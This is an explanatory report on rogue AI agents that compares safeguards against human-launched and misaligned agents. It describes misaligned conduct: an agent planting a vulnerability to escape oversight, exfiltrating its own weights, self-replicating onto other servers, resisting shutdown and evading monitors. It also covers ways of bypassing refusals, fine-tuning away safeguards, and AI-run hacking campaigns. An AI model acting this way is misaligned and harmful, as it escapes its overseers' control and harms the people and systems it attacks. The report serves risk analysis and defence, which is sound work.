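# Which safety measures stop rogue AI agents launched by people, and which stop agents that go rogue through misalignment

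## Two origins of rogue AI agents

An AI agent is a program in which an AI model, usually a large language model, works towards a goal over many steps. It runs commands, visits websites, reads the results and chooses its next action, often for hours without anyone's approval. A rogue AI agent does this outside any legitimate operator's control, keeps itself running and gathers the resources to do so. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) groups the relevant behaviours under autonomy and control risks: an agent copies itself or establishes a lasting presence on other machines, obtains computing power, money or information beyond its remit, and acts to prevent people from shutting it down or correcting it.

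A rogue AI agent is human-launched if a person sets it running as a rogue agent on purpose, for instance a criminal who wants software that earns money and survives attempts to remove it. It is spontaneously misaligned if a company built it for ordinary work and it escapes the company's control because of goals or dispositions that no person intended, usually as a result of its training. The distinction matters because developers and governments have different means of dealing with malicious people and misbehaving models, and a measure designed for one may not affect the other.

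Recent papers describe both origins. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes loss-of-control scenarios that range from accidental to intentional, including ones that people could cause by deliberately releasing highly agentic systems. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) had AI models break into test servers and install working copies of a model there. They distinguish "AI worms" that people deploy deliberately from agents that replicate on their own initiative, and call only the second kind "rogue". This report uses the word for both kinds, so it describes what an agent is doing rather than how it began. A data-centre operator who finds such an agent on a server will often know only what it is doing.

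### What counts as rogue

The term "rogue" is disputed. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) calls it an unhelpful anthropomorphism that obscures important issues. Mint's *Rogue Chinese bots*, an opinion column of October 2026, calls it fuzzy and illustrates this with a fleet of AI agents that researchers found on a cloud platform run by the Chinese company Tencent. To find out which entrance to Chengdu Zoo most people use, the agents tried to get around a map service's anti-bot protections and probed protected IT systems. The researchers found no evidence that the agents reached private systems, and Tencent traced the activity to evaluations of other companies' models. One of the researchers, Rowan Howard-Jones, roughly defines rogue behaviour as acting outside the bounds of a task. For example, if a customer asks an agent for a bank balance but forgets to supply the login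 details, the agent should not hack into the bank.

That is a much lower bar than survival outside an operator's control. The zoo agents overstepped their task while still running on Tencent's platform, where Tencent could presumably have switched them off. In *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, Sourbut (2026) distinguishes breaking into other people's systems, breaking out of containment, full escape, and insider infiltration. By his account, break-ins and break-outs have already happened, while full escape and insider infiltration were still hypothetical in October 2026, though perhaps not far off. Full escape comes closest to the strict sense of a rogue agent. Most of the evidence on rogue agents therefore concerns precursors, namely laboratory tests and incidents that stopped short of escape.

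The definition of a rogue agent specifies a "legitimate operator", so it includes an agent that still obeys the criminal who launched it. Nobody with a right to run that agent, or to answer for it, can stop it. The agent would not meet the definition of loss of control in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which is AI systems operating "outside of anyone's control", where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. If the criminal also loses control of the agent, it meets both definitions.

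### Unintended, but not uncaused

Calling an agent "spontaneously misaligned" means only that no person intended its misalignment. The agent may still have reasons for turning on people. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) similarly uses "unintentional" for a loss of control that humans did not intend, whether or not the AI did.

Misalignment usually arises in training. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out the safety strategy of the AI company Google DeepMind, describes two causes. In specification gaming, the reward or the training data favour behaviour that the developers did not want. In goal misgeneralisation, the training data fit several possible goals and the model learns the wrong one, but the difference shows only in new situations.

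Their worked example combines the two. Developers train a coding agent and reward it based on how many of its code changes are deployed. It acquires the goal of getting changes deployed rather than writing good code, and it learns to take shortcuts where reviewers are unlikely to notice. The developers are satisfied with its results, so they give it more permissions and less oversight. The agent then deploys a change containing a vulnerability that lets it deploy later code without any oversight. Nobody wanted this outcome, but inspecting the reward scheme could have revealed its cause.

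Another AI system may even cause an agent's misalignment. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) describes how, if AI agents take over AI research inside companies, a misaligned agent could poison training data or reward models so that its successor is misaligned too. The successor would still count as spontaneously misaligned, since no person intended the misalignment.

It is uncertain how readily current models go rogue through misalignment. According to Air and colleagues, the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, saw no model try to replicate itself spontaneously in its tests, although the models' score for the ability to do so rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. Most recorded attempts followed specific triggers. In one experiment that Air and colleagues cite, researchers trained Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that further training would make it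 comply with harmful requests. The model then copied out its own weights (the learned numbers needed to run it) in 35–80% of trials, against 0.5% in the control condition. This is evidence that a model can become disposed to copy itself out, but weak evidence about how often one would do so in ordinary use. Air and colleagues expect the risk to grow as companies train models for longer tasks, since an agent does better at a long task if it survives, holds more resources and avoids shutdown.

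### How Google DeepMind sorts the risks

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) lists misuse, misalignment and structural risks among the common categories of AI risk, citing Shah and colleagues. Their DeepMind scheme has four areas in all.

| Risk area | Definition | Main driver of the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A user deliberately instructs the AI system to do harm that its developer does not intend | The user is an adversary |
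| Misalignment | The AI system knowingly does harm that its developer does not intend | The AI is an adversary |
| Mistakes | A short run of outputs does harm, and the AI system did not know that it would | The real world is complex |
| Structural risks | Harm arises among many people, organisations or AI systems, and a change to any single one would not have prevented it | Incentives and culture |

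"Knowingly" has a broad technical meaning here. Harm counts as misalignment if the reason for it lies in the AI system or its training process, so that the system could in principle predict it. The model need not be able to put the reason into words, as long as researchers could train a detector to read it from the model's internal activity. Flattery that the model learned from human raters is therefore misalignment. If the model jokes about death and upsets a user who, unknown to it, is at a funeral, that is a mistake, because the reason lies outside the system. The definition doesn't require malice or awareness, which partly answers the complaint about anthropomorphism. *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, 2025) gives a plainer example, in which a person asks an AI system to book cinema tickets and it hacks the ticketing system to get seats that other people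 already hold.

Shah and colleagues at DeepMind sort pathways to harm by which actor, if any, has bad intent, so that each area collects the pathways that similar defences can address. Their premise is that defences against bad human actors differ a good deal from defences against bad AI actors. The developer can try to keep a malicious user, who starts outside the system, away from dangerous capabilities. A misaligned model is already inside, with whatever permissions its work requires, so the developer has to train it better or contain it. Shah and colleagues deliberately do not sort by concrete outcomes, such as loss of human control. A rogue agent is an outcome of that sort, so it falls under misuse or misalignment depending on how it came about.

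They also caution that the areas are "neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive". Their example is a misaligned AI system that recruits a malicious person to help it steal its own weights, which combines misuse with misalignment. They expect defences from both areas to still help in such cases, and leave defences specific to combinations for future work. Some critics go further and argue that many realistic cases do not fit the categories.

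The definitions of misuse and misalignment also miss some rogue agents, because both refer to harm against the developer's intent. If a state agency trains an agent from scratch as a self-spreading weapon, and the agent does what its makers wanted, it fits neither definition, even though people plainly launched it. Asking whether any person meant the agent to run as a rogue avoids this problem.

### The path from a person and the path from a model

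People can launch rogue agents deliberately. Air and colleagues point to state-aligned groups and criminals, whose purposes include collecting intelligence, evading sanctions and keeping a foothold in a hacked network while defenders respond.

The person then needs access to a capable model. This may be a hosted model, which users can reach only through the servers of its developer or another provider, or an open-weight model, which anyone can download, run and retrain. The person could also use stolen weights. Because many developers train their models to refuse harmful requests, the next step is to remove or bypass these safeguards. A user of a hosted model can present the job as something innocent, such as a security exercise. Someone who holds the weights can retrain the model until it stops refusing. The person can then launch the agent simply by connecting the model to a harness, the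 software that lets it run commands and use tools, giving it an objective and leaving it to work.

An agent can also go rogue through misalignment, without anyone intending it. This begins with an unwanted disposition, for which *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) lists five candidates: exploration beyond what the operator has authorised, self-preservation, power-seeking, favouritism towards AI systems, and approval-seeking at the expense of truth. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a loss of control requires sufficient capability, a propensity to use it harmfully, and a setting in which the system has, or can gain, the access it needs. AI companies themselves may provide that setting. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* quotes a finding that agents working inside them plausibly have "the means, motive, and opportunity to start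 small rogue deployments".

The agent must then leave the systems it is authorised to run on. It might copy its weights to an outside machine, which researchers call self-exfiltration, or set up a different model elsewhere to continue its work. Air and colleagues note that this makes the misalignment path harder than a launch by a person. A person can choose a small open-weight model that runs on one or two rented processors, whereas a rogue frontier model has to get its own weights out or recreate them, and may then need specialised infrastructure to run. However, smaller models are improving, and an escaping system might train a cheaper imitation of itself or substitute another model.

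Parts of this path have already occurred. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* mentions a December 2025 study in which scientists linked to the Chinese company Alibaba reported that an experimental agent broke out of its test environment and mined cryptocurrency without permission. The mining was an attempt to gather resources after escaping, but the incident is not evidence of lasting survival.

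Once running outside its developer's control, a rogue agent has the same needs whether people launched it or it escaped through misalignment. It needs processors, money or some substitute for it (stolen accounts, hacked servers), and a way to persist when defenders shut down one of its copies. RepliBench, a set of tests for self-replication, covers much the same needs. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that the leading models did well at obtaining computing power but struggled to copy themselves onto it and to keep their access. Air and colleagues have since shown models copying themselves onto weakly defended machines. They put the price of hardware for the open-weight models they tested at between $1 and $8 an hour, so price is no great obstacle at small scale.

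Some frameworks sort incidents without regard to origin. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) divides loss of control into adversarial cases, in which an AI system intentionally seeks to undermine human control, and accidental ones, which result from systemic failures. It prescribes escalating responses for adversarial cases and circuit-breakers for accidental ones. An agent that resists shutdown because a criminal told it to and one that resists because of its training would both appear to count as adversarial.

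The two kinds of rogue agent still differ somewhat, because a person who launches an agent may stay to pay its bills, lend it an identity or restart it after a shutdown. A misaligned agent starts without such a helper, though it may find one, as in DeepMind's example of a recruited accomplice.

### A test for safety measures

A preventive measure works by blocking a step that the agent, or the person behind it, has to take. If only one path contains that step, the measure cannot affect an agent that arrived by the other, and it is origin-specific. If both paths contain the step in the same form, the measure is origin-independent. Since a measure can act at more than one step, three questions help to place it:

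1. Does it need a human adversary to work on?
2. Does it need the model's cooperation?
3. Does it still work outside the developer's systems?

Some measures identify, exclude or deter a person. The clearest example is the threat of prison, which Shah and colleagues count among the institutions that make deliberate harm unappealing to most people. When an agent goes rogue through misalignment, there is nobody to deter unless the agent gains an accomplice. Measures that work only against a human adversary are therefore specific to agents launched by people.

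A measure depends on the model's cooperation if it works only while the model behaves as its developers trained it to. For instance, Shah and colleagues suggest training models to check with the user before any important and irreversible action. A misaligned model may skip the check, and a person who has the weights can train the model to stop checking. Such a measure can therefore fail whether the agent goes rogue through misalignment or is launched by a person, so assessing it requires identifying who can withdraw the model's cooperation.

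Location matters because developers control only their own systems. For example, DeepMind has proposed a "shield", a separate program that verifies each action before an AI system carries it out. Engineers have used one with an AI system that cools data centres. A shield works only where an operator has installed it. It could stop a misaligned agent before the agent leaves the developer's systems, but not afterwards, and it would never check the actions of an agent that someone launches at home from downloaded weights. A measure may therefore work equally well on agents of either origin inside the developer's systems, yet in practice reach agents of one origin far more often.

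Most safety measures are usually assigned in advance to one of the two origins. Shah and colleagues list refusal training, monitoring for malicious users, restricting access to vetted users, and securing model weights under misuse. Under misalignment they list better oversight during training, along with monitoring and access controls that treat the model as an untrusted insider. By the same logic, identity checks on customers would belong under misuse, but cutting a running agent off from processors and money does not clearly belong under either. Each assignment assumes that a measure acts on a particular step, and that assumption may be wrong.

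## Refusal training and misuse monitoring on hosted models

Every request to a hosted model passes through a provider's servers, so the company behind the model has several chances to stop a person who wants to launch a rogue agent. The company trains the model to decline harmful requests. Classifiers, separate programs that score text for signs of harm, check what users send and what the model produces. Staff and automated systems look for suspicious patterns across each account's activity, and the company closes accounts that break its rules. Developers built these safeguards mainly to stop malicious users. Much of the detailed evidence on how well these safeguards work comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and is therefore assessing its own work.

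### What each layer can block

Refusal training changes the model itself so that it declines harmful requests without any outside check. The model bases that decision only on its instructions, the conversation so far and the results of any tools it has used. It cannot look up who the user is, or what the same person asked from another account the day before.

A refusal also withholds only one piece of help. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic that used Claude to write news scripts and staff contracts. Claude refused to name real individuals as militants, an accusation that could have led the security forces to act against them. The operator attributed the claims to anonymous sources instead, and the rest of the operation continued until Anthropic removed the account.

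Refusal rates are a poor guide to how a model will behave as an agent. According to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, Anthropic argued in a November 2026 paper that refusal rates and single-prompt tests may not reveal how models behave in real situations. A model may answer properly at first but give in later, after the user changes the context, and an agent's context changes at every step.

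Classifiers can block harmful content even when the model doesn't refuse. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes Anthropic's basic design, in which one classifier checks the user's input and another checks the model's output as it is generated. The developers write a "constitution" that defines which categories of content are harmful and which are acceptable, use it to generate synthetic examples, and train the classifiers on them. To cover a new threat, they can revise the constitution and generate new training data. A classifier can block an answer partway through, but it usually checks one exchange at a time.

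Account review can detect misuse that isn't visible in a single exchange. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) explains that a sophisticated attack can span several interactions that each look harmless alone. To connect them, reviewers need to compare activity across time and accounts, so the provider has to keep records. Anthropic gives this reason in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* for storing data for 30 days, a policy it introduced with its model Fable 5.

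The last layer is suspension, which cuts a user off from the model. Between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic banned 832 accounts for breaking the cyber-related parts of its usage policy. Its automated safeguards and investigators had found them. Anthropic concluded from analysing these accounts that high-risk users now differ from low-risk ones in orchestration, meaning how far they have organised AI into a coordinated operation, and no longer in technical skill. Refusal training and classifiers for single exchanges are not well suited to detecting orchestration, because it shows in an account's behaviour over time.

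### How well classifiers work

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed measurements. It compares Anthropic's earlier design with three successors. All four systems were meant to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

The earlier design judged inputs and outputs separately. Its first successor, an "exchange classifier", judges each part of the answer together with the question that led to it. This made the safeguard harder to get past but increased the computing power it needed by half. The next version therefore sent all traffic through a small classifier and passed only suspicious exchanges to a larger one. The small classifier can tolerate many false alarms because it doesn't refuse anything itself.

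The final version switches to a linear probe for screening. As a model processes text, it computes internal numbers called activations. The probe multiplies these by learned weights and adds up the results to get a score for harm. Because the model already computes the activations, the probe adds almost no computation. For a model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the probe needs about 377,000 calculations per token (a word or part of a word), while a small separate classifier needs roughly 8 billion.

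The probe must produce a score after every token, but its training labels apply to whole exchanges. A harmful answer may open harmlessly, so ordinary training would push the probe to flag the harmless opening too. To avoid this, Cunningham and colleagues averaged the scores over 16 tokens and gave most weight to the points where the probe most strongly indicated harm. In use, the probe refers about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier. The final score for that traffic is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's.

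Anthropic paid outsiders to test the systems by attacking them. Each attacker tried to find a single method to extract detailed answers to eight forbidden questions. A method counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it worked on more than five of the eight, with answers at least half as detailed as those of an unprotected model.

| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Rate per 1,000 attempts | Share of real traffic refused | Computing cost, earlier design = 100 |
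|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design (separate input and output classifiers) | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage classifier | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe plus classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The clearest gain is that the final version needs less computation. Anthropic reported in 2025 that its original classifiers added 23% to the computation needed to run the model. If the earlier design in the table added about as much, the final version adds less than 1%. False refusals are also rare. In a month-long trial, the final system would have refused 0.05% of real traffic, and some of those requests were presumably harmful. The original classifiers refused 0.38%, but the comparable figure for the earlier design in this study was already 0.073%.

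The gain in robustness is less certain. At the earlier design's rate, attackers would have found three or four high-risk vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts, so finding only one could partly be luck. The systems also protected different Claude models, and Anthropic changed the questions and the bounties between rounds. In about 1,700 hours, no attacker found a method that got the final system to answer all eight questions. Nobody had found one for the two-stage system either, until experts outside the bounty programme did so using automated tools and considerable effort.

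An attacker who gets past a classifier may still end up with a worse model. Cunningham and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 a set of difficult science questions, and it answered 74.2% correctly. Under two attacks that worked against the earlier design, its accuracy fell to 32.3% and 49%. They caution that attackers could probably find methods that reduce accuracy less.

These results concern dangerous knowledge, where one detailed answer may be all an attacker wants. A person launching a rogue agent wants the model to take thousands of ordinary actions, such as scanning a network, logging in to a server or renting a machine, which security staff also do every day. A constitution that separates malicious from legitimate uses of these actions is much harder to write, so the low rates in the table probably overstate how well classifiers would stop someone from running a rogue agent.

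### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

In September 2025 Anthropic detected a hacking campaign that relied on Claude Code, its tool for having Claude write and run software. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group that the company calls GTG-1002. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the intrusions succeeded.

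The operators picked the targets. Their software used Claude to split each attack into technical tasks and gave these to other instances of Claude, which mapped networks, looked for vulnerabilities, wrote code to exploit them, tried stolen passwords and sorted stolen data by its value to an intelligence service. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80–90% of the tactical work.

People stepped in mainly to approve the move from reconnaissance to attack, the use of stolen credentials and the final choice of data to take. In one sequence Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes.

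Claude's training should have led it to refuse, but the operators claimed to work for legitimate cybersecurity firms and to be testing defences, and each task looked legitimate without the wider context. The pattern of activity eventually exposed the campaign. At its peak the group sent thousands of requests, at a sustained rate of several operations per second, which no human team could match. Over the next ten days Anthropic traced the extent of the operation, banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and coordinated with the authorities. It later improved its classifiers for cyberattacks and began work on earlier detection.

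So account review worked after refusal training had failed, but by then the group had broken into several organisations. Anthropic also found signs that the operators had passed their access to other teams, and closing Claude accounts would not remove those teams from the victims' networks. One of the group's main difficulties was Claude's unreliability, rather than any safeguard. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made up results, such as passwords that did not work, so the operators had to check everything. This problem should shrink as models become more reliable.

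GTG-1002's agents do not meet the definition of a rogue agent because people approved the important steps and the agents could run only as long as Anthropic served them. The bans were effective because of that dependence.

### Cases from 2026

Anthropic's September 2026 threat report covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, several of which needed less supervision. A Chinese-speaking group, GTG-10007, targeted about fifty organisations. Its lead agents divided work among many subagents and kept target lists and stolen credentials from one session to the next. Thirteen more agents collected documents on a fixed schedule without human involvement, and the group's research into software vulnerabilities continued while the people running it were away. A Russian espionage group, GTG-20006, had agents check whether security products detected its malware and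 rebuild any that was detected. People still chose the targets and reviewed the results.

Fast attacks are a problem for any safeguard that has to gather evidence before acting. Anthropic describes suspected affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters who went from one stolen developer token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours. A provider that needs days to recognise a campaign can cut it short, but may not prevent the first breach.

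Suspending accounts is also less effective when attackers use someone else's. Software usually connects to a hosted model with an API key, a secret code that identifies the paying customer. One French-speaking hacktivist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys, mixing the traffic with that of the keys' legitimate owners. ShinyHunters affiliates used a single stolen key for about three weeks. The provider then has to distinguish the thief's requests from the customer's, and disabling the key also interrupts the customer's work.

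Attackers can also switch between models. *Over 575 malicious OpenClaw skills delivered malware to Windows and macOS* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that the security company Acronis found one operator directing attacks in several countries using more than ten AI models connected to hacking tools. The operator assigned the agents tasks and followed their progress through messaging apps.

In October 2026 Microsoft linked a large attack on customers of the software company ConnectWise to a Chinese state-aligned group using ARTEX, an open-source framework for AI hacking agents. ARTEX works with any AI model, according to Tom's Hardware's *China-aligned hackers deploy AI agents in massive ConnectWise supply chain attack*. *Microsoft blames ConnectWise attacks on Chinese state hacker using ARTEX AI agents* (Greig, 2026) quotes Microsoft as saying that most of the targeting failed, but that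 the group quickly gained lasting privileged access at many organisations. Users of such a framework who are banned by one provider can connect it to another provider's model, or to an open-weight model that no provider monitors.

Other developers also ban accounts. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026) describes two influence operations, one from Russia and one from Iran. OpenAI banned the accounts involved but did not disclose how many, as CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* notes.

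Threat reports show that account review can find people who direct agents through a hosted model, but not what share it finds, because the reports include only the operations that a company caught. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable and Mythos models, which have extra safeguards. This may mean that the safeguards work, or that weaker models were enough for attackers. At least one attacker, a Russian-speaking criminal, wanted a stronger model and tried more than a dozen ways to get access to an unreleased Claude model, all of which failed.

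### The same layers against a misaligned agent

Refusal training works mainly against rogue agents that people launch, because it depends on someone making a harmful request and on the model faithfully applying what it learned. An agent acting on its own goals receives no such request. Nobody asked the coding agent in DeepMind's example to plant a vulnerability, so it had nothing to refuse. Such a model could refuse every harmful request, including those in refusal tests, and still pursue its own goal.

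Refusal training may also help a little against misaligned agents. A model that has learned not to hack on request might be less inclined to hack unprompted, though that depends on how training shapes a model's goals in general. If a misaligned agent delegates a harmful task to a different model, that model may refuse. But GTG-1002's subagents accepted harmful tasks because each looked routine, and a misaligned agent could divide up its work in the same way.

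Classifiers depend less on there being a human adversary, because they can work without a malicious user and even if the model is dishonest. An exchange classifier, which compares the output with the request, might suit misaligned agents well. It could flag an agent that starts copying password files when its user asked for help with a spreadsheet, but someone would have to train it to recognise such behaviour. The success rates that Cunningham and colleagues measured don't show how well this would work, because they reflect how hard it is for a person to get a protected model to answer forbidden questions.

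Of the safeguards against misuse, account review is the most applicable to misaligned agents, because logs of an agent breaking into a database look much the same whether a criminal ordered it or the agent did it unprompted. Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, released as a public beta in November 2026, provide this kind of review for organisations that do not want the provider to keep their data. Conversations stay in storage that the customer controls, automated systems search them for patterns across many requests, and the customer's security team investigates any alert. According to Help Net Security, this can reveal deliberate misuse as well as agents that exceed their users' intentions, for example by exploiting a vulnerability to enter an internal database.

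Alerting the customer makes sense if an agent is misaligned or someone has stolen the customer's key, because the customer is then a victim and has good reason to act. It makes less sense if the customer is the attacker.

Monitoring for misalignment also has to work against an agent that may know it is being watched. OpenAI has begun testing its monitoring systems on recorded and simulated incidents, including attempts by advanced agents to evade or disable the monitoring, according to Business Standard's description of an October 2026 OpenAI publication.

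The greatest danger may lie outside customer accounts. A developer's own staff use models with wider permissions, sometimes before release, and reviewing customer accounts doesn't cover that use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) treats internal use separately, with its own monitoring and blocking systems. The company considers catastrophic harm from misalignment less likely in external use than in internal use, but it is less confident of preventing such harm in external use, where it calls mitigation only "somewhat likely".

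Account suspension works the same way on both kinds of agent, as long as the agent still relies on a hosted model. A misaligned agent that had escaped and was running on stolen API keys would look to the provider much like a criminal who had stolen them, and disabling the keys would stop either one until it found another source of access. Suspension can't stop an agent that runs on its own copy of a model's weights, because there is no account to close.

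## Safeguards on openly released models

A person who downloads an open-weight model can run it on their own or rented machine, where the developer can't see any requests. Developers can release filters with the model, but anyone who runs it can easily disable them (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*).

Refusals are harder to remove than filters because they are part of the weights. Removing them usually takes fine-tuning, or training the model a little further on selected examples. Casper and colleagues report that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards, so a person who wants a compliant model may not need to do this themselves.

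The developer also can't take back an open release. In April 2025 OpenAI reverted an update to its hosted model GPT-4o after outside evaluators found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. If gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over 3 million downloads a month, had a similar problem, OpenAI could stop distributing it, but existing copies would keep working.

Someone who wants to launch a rogue agent faces the fewest safeguards with an open-weight model. A customer of a hosted model has to deceive the provider for as long as the agent runs, and someone who steals a model has to break into a well-defended company, but someone who downloads an open-weight model does nothing suspicious until the agent starts work.

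### How reliably people can remove refusals

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 21 open-weight models keep refusing harmful requests after being tampered with. Five of the models had extra training meant to resist tampering. The researchers tried nine kinds of tampering on each model and searched 40 configurations of each kind for the most damaging one. They scored the models' answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, with higher scores for answers that were compliant, specific and convincing.

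The study counted only tampering configurations that lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test by at most 10%. Without this limit, tampering can produce a model that agrees to every request but can do little. Tampering lowered one model's accuracy on the test from 59% to 18%. The limit matters for rogue agents too, because an agent that has lost most of its ability is unlikely to survive for long.

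Even with the limit, every model scored above 0.74 under its most effective form of tampering. Most of the models had up to 8 billion parameters. In preliminary tests, two larger models, with 32 and 70 billion parameters, scored 0.88 and 0.93.

Some recent models hardly need tampering to be used for hacking. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK AI Security Institute reports that safeguards largely did not interfere with its hacking tests on new open-weight models. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but a few repeat attempts got past the refusals.

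### Palisade's self-replication experiment

In May 2026, Air and colleagues at the lab Palisade Research published the most direct test so far of what a person could launch with openly released models. They gave an AI agent a single prompt telling it to break into another computer on a test network, obtain login details and install a working copy of a model there. The copy had to include the weights, the software that runs them and the agent's harness. Nobody helped the agent during the run, which counted as a success if the new copy answered a query.

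The researchers built each target as a web application with one simple flaw of a type common in real software. They ran over 1,000 experiments with different targets, prompts and models. The table covers the runs against the first target.

| Model | Runs | Refused | Success, refusals excluded | Success, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B (open) | 124 | 62% | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B (open) | 26 | 4% | 0% | 0% |
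| Qwen3.6-35B (open) | 31 | 0% | 13% | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B (open) | 59 | 19% | 33% | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4 (closed) | 36 | 0% | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (closed) | 43 | 14% | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (closed) | 40 | 10% | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 (closed) | 50 | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 (closed) | 127 | 33% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (closed) | 82 | 56% | 33% | 15% |

The headline results exclude refusals, which makes sense for open-weight models because a person can train refusals away. For the closed models, the last column is closer to what a user would have seen in these tests. Refusals were also inconsistent. Qwen3.5-122B refused 62% of the time against the first target, never in 114 runs against the second, and 78% of the time in the third stage.

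Breaking in was often easier than producing a working copy. Claude Opus 4.5 gained full control of the target in every run that it did not refuse, but only 16% of those runs ended with a working copy. Qwen3.5-122B gained full control in 64% of runs and produced a working copy in 19%. Many attempts failed at transferring a very large file or getting the model to run, both everyday tasks for engineers who work with AI.

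Air and colleagues also tested whether a copy could make further copies. They rented machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, and started Qwen3.6-27B on the first. It broke into the second machine and installed a copy of itself there. That copy did the same to the third machine, and the third machine's copy did the same to the fourth. Each target had a different security flaw. The chain took 2 hours 41 minutes from a single prompt, and the researchers stopped it while the last copy could still continue.

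Qwen3.5-122B needs two H100 processors, which cost $5–8 an hour to rent. Qwen3.6-27B runs on a single A100 at $1–2 an hour, and Air and colleagues expect high-end consumer graphics cards to handle models of its size.

The experiment made several things easier than they would be outside a laboratory:

- The prompt named the target, so the agent did not have to find a vulnerable machine.
- The targets had no firewalls for web traffic, intrusion detection or other defences, and they exposed login details that real applications rarely store in such places.
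- Every target had processors powerful enough to run the model, which few servers on the open internet have.

Air and colleagues think finding suitable machines would probably be the main obstacle in practice. But they did not fine-tune any model for the task or tailor the harness to it, and doing either could raise the success rates.

The matching figures of 33% for open and closed models are also less comparable than they look. Qwen3.6-27B copied its own weights, but the Claude and GPT agents installed a copy of Qwen3.5-122B, a larger file, because only their developers hold their weights. They also used a different harness, and GPT-5.4's figure comes from only 36 runs.

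Palisade's public simulator extends the results to a world with unlimited targets, where Claude Opus produced 13,000 copies in twelve hours. According to The Decoder's *AI agents that hack computers and replicate themselves*, the researchers call this an upper limit and expect hardened defences to stop most real attempts immediately.

The results are much more relevant to agents that people release deliberately than to agents that replicate on their own. The researchers told the agents to replicate, as a malicious person would, so the success rates measure ability rather than inclination. A misaligned frontier model would also first have to obtain its own weights. The experiment removed that barrier, so the 81% for Claude Opus 4.6 measures how well it could spread someone else's model.

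### How far open models lag behind

Closed models also matter to this route, because open ones tend to reach the same level some months later. *Open-weight models*, from the research organisation Epoch AI, put the average lag at four months in May 2026. On Epoch's capability index, which combines many tests, the best open models were 8 points behind, about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. An earlier Epoch estimate was three months and 7 points, so the lag has been fairly stable on this measure.

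The gap between open and closed models in hacking ability seems to have narrowed. AISI found in July 2026 that leading open models were 4 to 7 months behind, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The strongest open model it tested, GLM-5.2, came out in June 2026 and performed about as well on short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On long attacks through simulated company networks, GLM-5.2 matched the earlier Opus 4.5, although AISI considers this weaker evidence because it had fewer such networks to test on.

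This is worrying because Opus 4.6 was by far the best model in Palisade's replication test, and a month after Palisade published, people could download GLM-5.2, which has similar short-task hacking skills. Nobody has shown that GLM-5.2 replicates as reliably, and Palisade's runs depended as much on installing software as on hacking. But agents that people launch from open weights could succeed more often than 19% or 33% of the time.

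Open models may take longer to match the latest closed ones. AISI observed some of its largest jumps in hacking ability in April 2026, with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and cautions that its estimate does not predict when open models will repeat them. In the following months, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which became the strongest open-weight model on ExploitBench, a test built on 41 vulnerabilities in Chrome's V8 engine. TechInformed reports that it scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. The leading US models averaged about 76%. Kimi K3 never managed to run code of the attacker's choice, the most serious outcome, which the best comparison models achieved on an average of 20 of the 41 vulnerabilities.

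### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

A developer can't count on a released model to refuse harmful requests, but it can try to release one that lacks the dangerous knowledge. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) with biology relevant to weapons. They had a language model compile a list of technical terms, then searched the training data for documents containing at least two of them. A strict filter removed all such documents, about 8% of the main training data. In a milder version, a small classifier checked the flagged documents meant for the last phase of training and restored the harmless ones. The filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed to train the model.

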